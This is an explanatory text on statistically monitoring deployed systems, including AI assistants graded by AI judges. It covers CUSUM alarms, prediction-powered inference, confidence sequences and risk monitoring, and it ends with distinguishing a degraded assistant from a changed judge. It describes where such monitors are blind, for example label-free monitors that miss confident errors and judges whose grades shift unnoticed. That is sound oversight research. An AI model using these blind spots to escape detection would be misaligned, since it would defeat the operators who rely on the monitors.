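The alarm comes at the ninth audit after the fall. The company's original rule, an alarm at 60 or fewer solved conversations, would not have been triggered in any of these months. The month after *S* was last zero is also an estimate of when the change began. Here it is month 4, which is correct.

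*XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) tabulates the average performance of such alarms. With these settings, false alarms come once every 931 observations on average, and a shift of one standard deviation takes an average of 10.4 observations to detect. The fall to 65% is slightly larger than that and would take about nine months to detect, compared with more than three years for the earlier rule at 55 solved conversations, which gives false alarms about as rarely. For a large shift, such as a fall to 55%, the rule at 60 would usually raise an alarm in the first month, while Page's alarm would take two or three months. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both kinds of chart together.

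The company's alarm responds only when the solved share is below what the rating implies. An agency that wants to detect errors in either direction keeps a second total for the opposite sign. Adding it halves the average time between false alarms to 465 observations and leaves the detection delay about the same. The next table converts these two-sided figures into calendar time.

| Benchmark data | Average time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Delay for half a standard deviation | Publication lag to add |
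|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly (flu visits) | 9 years | 10 weeks | 38 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Monthly (the company's audits) | 39 years | 10 months | 3 years | 1 month, if the auditors take that long |
| Quarterly (GDP) | 116 years | 2.6 years | 9.5 years | 1 month |
| Yearly (payroll tax counts) | 465 years | 10 years | 38 years | 6–11 months |

The standard deviation in each row is for a single observation, and it is usually smaller for less frequent data. If the company pooled its audits into one yearly figure based on 1,200 conversations, the standard deviation would drop to 1.3 points. The fall to 65% would then be a shift of almost four standard deviations, and Page's alarm would detect it in about two years, which is faster than the ten years in the table but much slower than checking every month.

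With yearly data, a limit of 5 gives a false alarm every 465 years on average, which is needlessly rare. A limit of 3 gives one every 59 years and takes an average of 6.4 years to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Even a limit of 2, which gives a false alarm every 19 years, takes 4.4 years to detect that shift, so a yearly benchmark is slow to detect modest changes at any setting.

*Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (Fremdt, 2013) adapts Page's method to regression. The procedure measures how far the running total of the misses has moved from its lowest or highest point so far. Fremdt designed it to reduce the extra delay in detecting late breaks, but it only partly succeeded in Otto and Breitung's simulations. The delay grew from 54 observations for a break after 100 observations of monitoring to 264 for a break after 1,000, because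 the limit still widened with time.

### When forecast errors grow

Forecasters often care less about whether *a* or *b* has changed than about whether their forecasts have become worse. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as new errors that are significantly larger than the model's errors on the data used to fit it. The forecaster chooses a measure of loss, usually the squared error, and calculates a "surprise loss" for each new forecast:

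surprise loss = new loss − average loss in the fitting data

The test statistic is the average surprise loss divided by its standard error. If it exceeds 1.645, the forecaster concludes that the model has broken down, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Forecasts that become more accurate do not count as a breakdown.

Suppose the company fitted its line to 36 audits with an average squared miss of 21. Over the next 12 audits the average is 46, about what a fall to 65% would produce, so the average surprise loss is 25. If the monthly losses have a standard deviation of 55, the standard error is 55 / √12, or 16. Giacomini and Rossi's correction for the limited length of the fitting period multiplies this by √(1 + 12/36), giving about 18. The statistic is 25 / 18, or about 1.4, so the test does not detect a breakdown, though Page's alarm would typically have gone off after nine months. Squaring the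 errors discards their sign, but a long run of misses in the same direction is the best evidence of a change in level.

In simulations by Giacomini and Rossi, their test was worse than standard break tests at detecting a single lasting change in the average. It did best when the average switched back and forth every 50 observations, and it was the only test that detected an increase in noise.

Errors can grow without any change in the line. If the audits become noisier, perhaps because staff check 50 conversations instead of 100, the average squared miss roughly doubles while the old line remains the best available. Overfitting also tends to make errors larger on new data, because a fitted line matches its own data slightly too well. Giacomini and Rossi's overfitting correction for squared errors subtracts 2 × (error variance) × (number of coefficients) / (fitting observations) from the average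 surprise loss. For the company this is 2 × 21 × 2 / 36, or about 2.3. For a model with ten coefficients it would be nearly 12, more than half the original average loss.

A break can also leave the errors almost unchanged. A one-point shift in level raises the average squared error only from 21 to 22, because the shift adds its square, which is 1. A change in slope may add no error until the rating moves, as in the earlier example of crossing lines. A fall in noise can offset the added error from a line that fits worse.

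The forecast-breakdown test has an advantage when the proxy's own behaviour changes. Giacomini and Rossi simulated a relation with constant coefficients, using actual US unemployment figures as the predictor. Elliott and Müller's well-regarded test for structural breaks falsely detected a break in every run. The forecast-breakdown test gave about the right number of false alarms when it had at least 100 observations for fitting and 100 for testing. This difference matters under virtual drift, such as when the support company's customers start asking harder questions.

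Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to the Phillips curve, a relation that economists use to forecast inflation from unemployment and past inflation. Using the figures available at the time of each forecast, from 1978 to 2001, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts a year ahead, but little at shorter horizons. Using revised figures from 1948 to 2004, they found some evidence one month ahead and none at longer horizons. The revised figures were also monthly rather than quarterly and covered a much longer period, so revisions alone may not explain the different results. Inflation volatility and changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates helped predict when the forecasts would fail. In that analysis, the evidence for breakdowns a year ahead came from 1979 to 1987, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, rather than from the years under his successor, Alan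 Greenspan.

Some breakdowns don't require a change to the model. If only the noise has increased, the best single forecast stays the same, but the forecaster should publish a wider range around it. A small break may not justify refitting the line either. After three audits, an estimate of the new level is uncertain by about 2.7 points, so replacing an old line that is one point off would probably make the next forecast worse.

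One enormous error can also go undetected. Suppose a single quarter has a surprise loss of *D* and the other 39 have none. The average and its usual standard error are both *D*/40, so the statistic equals 1 however large *D* is. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, found a closely related problem: tests that compare two forecasts over a whole sample lose their power when a brief shock is very large. They studied professional forecasters' estimates of US GDP across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and recommend methods designed for short episodes, including one based on the largest value. An average over many quarters would also have diluted GDPNow's miss in early 2025.

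### What else can set off an alarm

Most standard limits assume that one month's gap does not help predict the next. The errors in Google Flu Trends and the US payroll estimates violated this assumption. Bourazas shows the effect on a Page alarm that should give one false alarm every 200 observations. False alarms come every 38 observations if half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, and every 743 if deviations tend to reverse. In the second case, the alarm also becomes slow to detect real changes.

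The usual remedy is to model the carry-over, subtract the part of each gap that last month's gap predicts, and run the alarm on the remainder. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes real shifts harder to detect. When half of each deviation carries over, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the gap becomes a shift of only 0.58 standard deviations in the remainder, and detection takes more than 25 observations instead of 10. Otto and Breitung describe an alternative that keeps the original gaps and increases the estimate of σ to allow for the carry-over. Both methods require enough stable data to estimate the strength of the carry-over.

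Extra noise can also look like a shift. If the company's audits became twice as variable around an unchanged average, its one-sided Page alarm would go off every 27 months instead of every 931, according to the SAS tables. A second chart that tracks the squared gaps can help distinguish noise from a shift, although squared gaps also grow when the average changes.

Slow drift causes the opposite problem. Suppose the solved share falls by half a point a month while the rating stays at 80%. Page's alarm would take roughly a year, by which time the share would have fallen about six points. Frequent refitting, like recalibration, can hide such a drift. If the company resets the expected share each month to the average of the previous 12 audits, its forecasts are never more than about three points too high, even after the share has fallen by 20 points. It should therefore also compare new audits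 with a line that it fitted once and never refitted. For past data, Jukka Nyblom's test (1989) assumes that the coefficients may take a small random step every month and checks whether the size of those steps is zero. It suits gradual change better than Chow's test but does not estimate when the change began.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. The company's alarm would look the same whether it had changed its survey, received more refund requests, started handing out vouchers or trained its auditors to be stricter. In the last case, the rating is as good as before and the benchmark has changed. Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in the Bank of England working paper *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, list the difficulty of establishing a cause as a drawback of CUSUM tests. An estimated date for the change helps because the company can check what else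 happened that month, but the date is uncertain.

### Breaks at the end of the data

A monitor is most useful soon after a relation changes, when there are few observations from after the change. The tests of Chow, Andrews, and Bai and Perron typically need 10% to 15% of the data to come after the break. Groen and colleagues' conclusion that these tests cannot detect a break in real time is slightly too strong, since the largest-F test detected 47% of the late breaks in Otto and Breitung's simulations even though it did not test the true break date. But those breaks were followed by 20 observations, which is five years of quarterly GDP figures.

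This limitation mattered during the inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank regarded the 2021 rise in inflation as temporary and did not tighten policy until 2022. *On the Detection of Structural Breaks* (Hall, Tavlas and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard break tests could not have helped the two banks, because such tests have very little power at the end of the data and do not use the knowledge that a major shock has just occurred.

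Hall and colleagues propose testing for a break after a known shock and repeating the test as new data arrive. Knowing roughly when to look makes the test more powerful because searching fewer dates allows a lower threshold, which is also why Chow's test has a lower threshold than the largest-F test. Their simulations suggest that this method would have found a break in inflation by the end of 2020. This retrospective result is weaker evidence than an alarm issued at the time, and anyone who ran the test after every apparent shock would also need to control the false alarms from repeated testing. Finding a break also doesn't show how long higher inflation will last, which the central banks misjudged.

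Large breaks can be easier to find. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, simulated 80 observations around a steady trend and then changed the trend. When growth per period changed by at least four standard deviations of the noise, they detected the change more than 90% of the time from the first new observation. When it changed by at least two standard deviations, two observations were enough. This is consistent with the low power that Hall and colleagues describe, because the breaks were large and the errors grew with every period. The support company's fall to 65% is only 1.1 standard deviations and does not grow.

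Castle and colleagues then reran forecasts of UK consumer prices month by month, using only data up to that month. Inflation rose from mid-2021 to a peak of over 9% in late 2022. They could detect most of the changes in trend after two large forecast errors in the same direction. They developed the method after the event, so its success is weak evidence of how many false alarms it would give in calmer years.

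Groen and colleagues tried to compensate for short histories by using more series. They ran a CUSUM on each of about 80 components of the UK retail prices index and raised an alarm when the largest cumulative sum crossed a limit adjusted for the number of series. Monitoring from 2001, this method signalled a possible break in 2005, while the same kind of test on the overall index found none. The approach works best when many series break at about the same time and in the same direction, like the industry errors behind the 2025 payroll revision. It can also raise an alarm that is irrelevant to the aggregate, because breaks in different components may cancel out. Groen and colleagues describe their evidence as "not overwhelming", and they found no sign of a break in the measure of inflation that the Bank of England targeted for much of the period.

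## Estimating an AI system's true performance from a few human labels

Many of the delays in the previous section arise because benchmark data are scarce. The support company audits only 100 conversations a month. An AI judge could grade every conversation within hours, but nobody knows how wrong its grades are until people check some of them. A label is a trusted verdict on a single output, such as an audit result. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites earlier work on healthcare AI that identified the shortage of labels as the central open problem in monitoring deployed systems.

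### Correcting a judge with a small sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few labels with many machine predictions. Their confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. The idea starts from an identity that holds for every output:

human verdict = judge's verdict + (human verdict − judge's verdict)

The average of the left side over all outputs is the target. The judge's average is cheap to calculate for every output, so people only need to estimate the average difference, and a random sample is enough for that:

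estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled outputs

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 200 from the same period, chosen at random. The judge passes 91% of these and people pass 84%, a difference of 7 points, so the estimated true pass rate is 90 − 7 = 83%.

To find the standard error, suppose the judge wrongly passed 8% of the labelled outputs and wrongly failed 1%. The difference is then −1 for 8% of them, +1 for 1% and 0 for the rest:

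variance of the difference = 0.08 + 0.01 − 0.07² = 0.0851

standard error = √(0.0851/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/10,000) ≈ 2.1 points

The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 84% with a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.1 points without a judge would take about 310 labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library called GLIDE, uses this ratio of effective to actual labels, here about 1.5, to measure how much a judge helps. The judge's uncorrected estimate of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, but it is probably about 7 points too high.

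A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge passed 91% of outputs at random, its mistakes would add noise to the difference and the standard error would rise to 3.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. The best weight is

λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the judge's verdicts]

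where *n* is the number of labelled outputs and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. In the example it is about 0.8, which gives an estimate of 83.2% and a standard error of 2.0 points. For the random judge it is zero, which leaves the labels alone. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the judge is biased.

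The support company could use a judge in this way to speed up its alarm. With 100 audits a month, Page's alarm took about nine months to detect a fall in the solved share from 70% to 65%. A judge that agreed with the auditors as closely as in this example would reduce the standard deviation of the monthly estimate from 4.6 to about 3.6 percentage points, and the average delay to about six months. Satisfaction scores like those in the Amazon study would not speed up the alarm, because they were almost unrelated to success and their best weight would be near zero.

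The method depends on how people choose which outputs to label. If the company audits only conversations that led to complaints, the average difference describes only those conversations. Auditors can still concentrate on doubtful cases if they record each conversation's chance of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods that use the model's uncertainty to choose items for labelling and weight each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. A conversation with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, and one with a 50% chance counts twice.

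The labels also have to be recent. Correcting this month's grades with last year's labels assumes that the judge and the auditors still differ by the same amount, which carries the same risk as recalibrating Google Flu Trends with its past errors. With recent labels, the estimate remains correct even if the judge and the auditors start to disagree more, and the size of the correction shows how much they differ. It doesn't show whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses that problem, which the next section covers.

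### Confidence sequences and bets

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals are wider, but they stay valid however often the company checks the data.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a hypothesis. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use such bets to monitor deployed models. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the failure rate is above some limit. After each label:

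new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (loss − limit))

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is now the size of the bet. With a limit of 30% and λ = 0.5, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.35 and a success multiplies it by 0.85. If the true failure rate is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20, setting off a false alarm, is then at most 5%, however long the company keeps looking.

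Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-process, a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the betting stops. To turn bets into a confidence sequence, the company bets separately against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which its wealth has not reached 20. The lowest remaining rate is a lower bound on the true one.

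The size of the bet affects the delay. If 45% of conversations fail from the first audit onwards, a bet of 0.5 typically reaches 20 after about 70 audited conversations. If 35% fail, the same bet makes no progress, because it loses slightly more on the successes than it gains on the failures. At that failure rate, a bet of 0.24 would reach 20 after roughly 520 conversations, or about five months of audits. In practice, software adjusts the bet as labels arrive, using only past labels so that the guarantee still holds.

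### Risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used confidence sequences to build an alarm for deployed models. Later work calls it supervised risk monitoring. "Risk" means the expected loss, which for the support company is the share of conversations that fail. The method compares two bounds:

- The upper bound on the starting risk comes from labels collected before launch, when the system was working acceptably.
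- The lower bound on the running risk comes from a confidence sequence. The running risk is the average risk from launch until now.

The operator also chooses a tolerance, the increase in risk that it is willing to accept. The alarm goes off when

lower bound on running risk > upper bound on starting risk + tolerance

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error rates. The alarm should not go off if people start asking different questions but the failure rate stays the same. This is an advantage over tests that detect any change in the inputs.

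Suppose the company labels 1,000 conversations before launch and 30% fail. A standard formula for the margin, √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)), gives 3.9 points, so the upper bound is 33.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off only if the lower bound on the running risk exceeds 38.9%. A rise in failures to 35% will almost certainly never trigger it. To detect such a rise, the company would need a smaller tolerance and more labels before launch.

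*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI judge. At each step, the method calculates a prediction-powered estimate of the risk from that step's labelled and unlabelled outputs, and builds the lower bound from these estimates. It calculates the upper bound on the starting risk in a similar way. The guarantee against false alarms requires a random sample of labels at every step, but it holds even if the judge is inaccurate.

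The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answered questions from existing test sets. Each step had one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, which a second model then judged. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions that the model could not answer correctly. The true running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with the second model's labels and step 530 without them.

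The gain depended on which model supplied the missing labels. The table gives the average step at which the alarm went off and the number of labels used between the change at step 200 and the alarm.

| Source of the missing labels | Alarm with λ fixed at 1 | Alarm with tuned λ | Labels used after the change (tuned λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human labels only) | about 530 | about 530 | about 330 |
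| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 | 309 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 | 298 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 | 277 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 | 272 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 | 250 |

The best judge saved about a quarter of the labels. Today's much stronger models would probably save more, but even a perfect judge could not have justified an alarm before step 280. The conditions were also favourable. The researchers accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would have lengthened every delay. The "human" labels were answer keys, which are cheaper and more consistent than people's judgements of open-ended conversations.

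The savings are modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible values. A single human verdict is 0 or 1, but with λ = 1 a step's prediction-powered estimate can range from −1 to 2. The confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range, so the judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to compensate. With an inaccurate judge and a fixed weight, the method can be slower than using labels alone. The tuned version, which estimates λ from the previous 60 steps, avoids most of this slowdown. It excludes the current step because choosing the weight using that step's labels could bias the estimate.

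### Failures that come late

The running risk starts at launch, so a long period of good performance hides a later failure. Suppose failures rise from 30% to 45% after a year. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average since launch has to pass 35%, and this takes six more months even if the company knows every outcome exactly. In general:

months until the average passes the tolerance = months before the failure × tolerance / (rise − tolerance)

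After two good years, a failure would take a year to detect. In practice it would take longer, because the company has only bounds on the system's true performance. With the 38.9% threshold from the earlier example, a failure after one year would take at least 17 months to detect.

The GLIDE library's tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* uses a simulation to show both sources of delay. Each week, a judge checks 100 conversations for hallucinations (false statements by the assistant), and people label 20 of them. The true hallucination rate is 28% for 15 weeks, then climbs steadily to 63% over the next 30 weeks. The company wants an alarm if the rate passes 30%.

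The true rate passed 30% in week 18. The true average since launch passed it in week 25, and the alarm came in week 38, when more than half of new conversations contained a hallucination. These results come from a single simulated run, with the allowed false-alarm rate set at 30%. The tutorial's alternative, computing a new confidence interval every week, first gave an alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. It also gave four false alarms in a 50-week run with no drift, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none.

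Monitoring the current risk instead of the average solves only part of the problem. Timans and colleagues use bets that test whether the risk is within the limit at every step, so a recent failure counts as a violation even if the average is still low. But the gambler loses money while the risk is within the limit. With a bet of 0.24, a year of audits at a 30% failure rate would typically shrink the wealth to about a thousandth of its starting value. If failures then rose to 35%, the alarm would take about 17 months instead of five.

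Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, build one confidence sequence forwards from the start and others backwards from the latest observation. They report a change when the two kinds no longer overlap. As with the backward sums in the previous section, this keeps old data from outweighing recent failures. The guarantee is weaker, however. Like that of Page's method, it limits how often false alarms occur on average rather than the chance of ever having one. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, suggest accepting this kind of guarantee where a late alarm is much worse than a false one. This is probably true for a support company that can investigate a false alarm in an afternoon.

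### Monitoring without labels

Some operators have no labels after launch, or get them only years later. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that any method for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels must assume something about how the data have changed.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data from before launch to choose a cut-off, and flag cases with predicted errors above it as likely errors. After launch, they track the share of cases flagged and subtract the share of cases falsely flagged before launch. The result is a lower bound on the error rate if false flags have not become more common.

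Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as the warning signal. Their assumption is slightly weaker: false flags may become more common, but by no more than the share of errors that the monitor misses. Because they designed their method for models that keep adjusting to new, unlabelled inputs, they also recalculate the cut-off after each adjustment, using the old labelled data.

The table uses invented numbers to show when these assumptions hold. The lower bound is the flagged share minus 5%, the share of false flags before launch.

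| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but correct | Wrong but not flagged | True error rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Harder questions that make the model unsure | 40% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 35% |
| Unusual wording, with answers still correct | 40% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| New refund rules, with confident old answers | 20% | 5% | 25% | 40% | 15% |

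The monitor works as intended when harder questions make the model unsure. Unusual wording violates both assumptions and causes a false alarm. The new refund rules violate neither assumption, and the lower bound of 15% is valid, but the monitor misses a doubling of the error rate. The assumptions protect only against false alarms, not against confident mistakes. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the flagged share is the same under the new rules as before launch.

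The refund case is an example of decoupling. Solozobov's loan experiment is an extreme version, in which none of the four label-free monitors reacted to altered outcomes. A label-free monitor can therefore detect virtual drift, in which the system receives more of the cases it is known to handle badly, but it may miss real drift completely.

The experiments fit this account. Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of artificial shifts by removing groups from a model's training data and bringing them back after launch, which left the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then trained income-prediction models on census data from one US state and applied them to other states and years, where that relation could also differ. The monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though 2% of its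 alarms were false. When they checked their assumption against the true outcomes, it held in about half of cases. The violations were usually small, often less than one percentage point.

Schirmer and colleagues had good results with images. Their monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when they added severe noise, and it detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to every input. It failed for one family of self-adjusting models, whose adjustments made the uncertainty scores nearly the same for all inputs. A warning signal based on how far each image was from typical examples of its class worked better, but the researchers needed labels to discover that the first signal had failed. The method is meant to work without labelled data from after launch, but they acknowledge that checking their assumption requires such data.

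Even a small number of labels helps. Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches on images with gradually increasing noise. The true running risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The alarm came at around step 760 with labels and a judge and at step 800 with labels alone, while the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues gave no alarm during the test. When labels arrive only at some steps, Zhang and colleagues use the label-free bound for the others, so their method still relies on that bound's assumption at those steps.

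### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even plentiful, accurate labels can give a misleading estimate of a system's performance if people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital's risk score gives 100 patients a 40% chance of septic shock. Doctors give them antibiotics, and only 10 develop it. The score looks four times too high, although 40 patients might have developed septic shock without the antibiotics. If the true untreated risk later rises to 60% and treatment still prevents three-quarters of cases, 15 patients develop it, so the 40% score still looks too high even though it is now too low.

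Researchers call this effect performativity. The target is the outcome patients would have had under standard care, which nobody observes for patients who received extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) considers monitoring only the untreated patients, because treatment has not changed their outcomes. However, most of these patients have low scores, and the mix of patients changes as doctors trust the score more or less. The overall error rate among untreated patients can therefore rise or fall while the score stays equally accurate.

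Their solution is to compare patients with the same score. Among untreated patients with a score of 40%, about 40% should have the event, however many such patients there are. This comparison is valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same score, those whom doctors treat and those whom they don't would have had the same risk without treatment. This holds if doctors decide only on the basis of the score. If they also use other recorded information, such as age, the monitor can compare patients who match on that too.
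- The difference between the two groups stays constant over time. Suppose doctors notice signs that nobody records and treat the sicker patients, so that untreated patients with a score of 40% have a true risk of 30%. If everyone's risk then rises by 10 points, the rate among untreated patients rises from 30% to 40%, and the monitor can still detect the change.

Neither condition holds if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients. The event rate among untreated patients would then fall, which could cause the monitor to falsely signal a change in the score's accuracy.

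Feng and colleagues detect changes with a version of Page's method, which adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes from every possible starting date and uses the largest total. They set the alarm limit by simulating outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed, so the limit adapts when the mix of untreated patients changes. In their main simulations, detection took longer when doctors followed the score more closely, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated. A competing method that reweighted untreated patients to represent all patients detected nothing when doctors' trust in the score was high.

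They also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020. The cause is unclear because the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were. The researchers ran the model on existing records, so its predictions had not influenced the doctors. The example therefore doesn't test how well the method handles such feedback, which it was designed to do.

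*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A high prediction may lead a doctor to schedule a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return. Each design pairs one of three things to check with one of two sources of data. In one source, doctors freely choose whether to schedule follow-up. In the other, the hospital assigns follow-up at random, with known probabilities that can favour the recommended option.

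| What the monitor checks | Requirements if doctors choose | Requirements if the hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| How often "will return" and "won't return" predictions are right | A record of everything that affects both the choice and the outcome; some chance of either option for every kind of patient; a trial period to learn how doctors choose | Some chance of either option for every kind of patient |
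| The same, within chosen groups of patients | As above, plus a minimum accuracy for each group | As above, plus a minimum accuracy for each group |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any chosen group | A record of everything that affects both the choice and the outcome; a tolerance | A tolerance |

The first two checks weight patients by inverse probability, the same method used for outputs chosen for labelling. A patient who received no follow-up, and had a 5% chance of receiving none, counts 20 times. The more closely doctors follow an accurate model, the more extreme these weights become. The third check doesn't use these weights, and in the simulations it was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allow for performativity. Its alarms are harder to interpret, though, because they may mean that the model was always overconfident in a small group.

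A naive monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest when the relation changed for all patients, but this was partly because follow-up had already made the model look worse before anything changed. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Randomising follow-up gave it to more patients than doctors did when they chose freely. This sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because fewer of them were left to observe. A hospital that considers withholding follow-up from some patients to improve monitoring should therefore first check by simulation whether this would help.

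The support company would face the same problem if staff phoned every customer whose conversation the AI judge had marked as failed. Many of those customers' issues would be solved by the time of the audit, so the judge would look too strict. The prediction-powered estimate would correctly describe the assistant and the staff together, but it would overstate what the assistant achieves alone. To measure the assistant alone, auditors could check the account records before anyone phones the customer. If that isn't possible, staff could delay the call for a small random share of the failed conversations until the audit is done.

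## Telling a worse system from a changed AI judge

Suppose the support company has an AI judge grade every conversation, and the share it passes falls from 90% in May to 82% in June. The assistant may have got worse. But the judge is also a language model, often run by another company, and a new version or a reworded instruction can lower its grades while the assistant stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". If the company mistakes one cause for the other, it may withdraw an assistant that hasn't got worse or ignore a real decline.

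Grades can also mislead when the judge has not changed. If customers start asking about a new product, the same judge may misgrade conversations unlike any it handled before. Researchers call both problems "judge drift", although they need different checks. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, uses the term for a change in the judge itself. *PromptOps*, by Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), uses it for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the cases have changed.

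### How judges change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months, using hourly requests to compare the probabilities that the models gave to a single output token. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. None is confirmed. Two providers replied that they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The method needs no human labels, but it shows only that a model has changed, and the change may not affect the grades it gives. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes that include further training, compression and a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model).

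Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how upgrades change grades by having the old and new versions of three judges grade the same research proposals. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the grades. The third column gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that differed between versions, and the fourth gives how far this exceeds the turnover when one version grades the proposals twice.

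| Upgrade | Average shift | Turnover in the top 30% | Excess over repeat grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Newer judges are therefore not always stricter, and the average can hide the main problem. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same grade but still wrote specific comments on each, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

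Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test gradings of items of known quality before a company switches judges. If only the level of the grades has moved, the company can recalibrate them. If the ranking has changed, it should regrade old outputs with the new judge or keep the old one. If the new judge no longer separates good outputs from bad, the company should not use it. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The thresholds indicated recalibration, and a larger test confirmed that the new version was stricter. The test items were less reliable for estimating the size of the shift. They gave 0.45 SD for the GPT upgrade, compared with 0.73 SD on the wider set of proposals, and overstated the shift for Gemma, at 0.30 SD instead of 0.11 SD.

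The software around a judge can also change its verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their program counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A, and they hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Any test of a judge should use the same instructions and software as the live grading.

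### Fixed anchors and two betting processes

*Who Drifted* proposes a monitor that tries to say which of the two, system or judge, has changed. It works as follows:

1. A cheap judge grades every output from 0 to 1 on several criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness.
2. A strong judge grades a random sample, 30% in the main experiments. A betting process (an e-process, as in the previous section) combines both judges' grades and bets that quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level.
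3. After every fifth output, the strong judge also regrades one item from an anchor set. This is a fixed collection of items, here 200, with human grades that never change. A second betting process bets that the judge's gap from the human grades has changed.
4. A rule turns the two alarms into one of three verdicts: none, system or judge.

Li defines the gap on an anchor as

g = (judge's grade − human grade + 1) / 2

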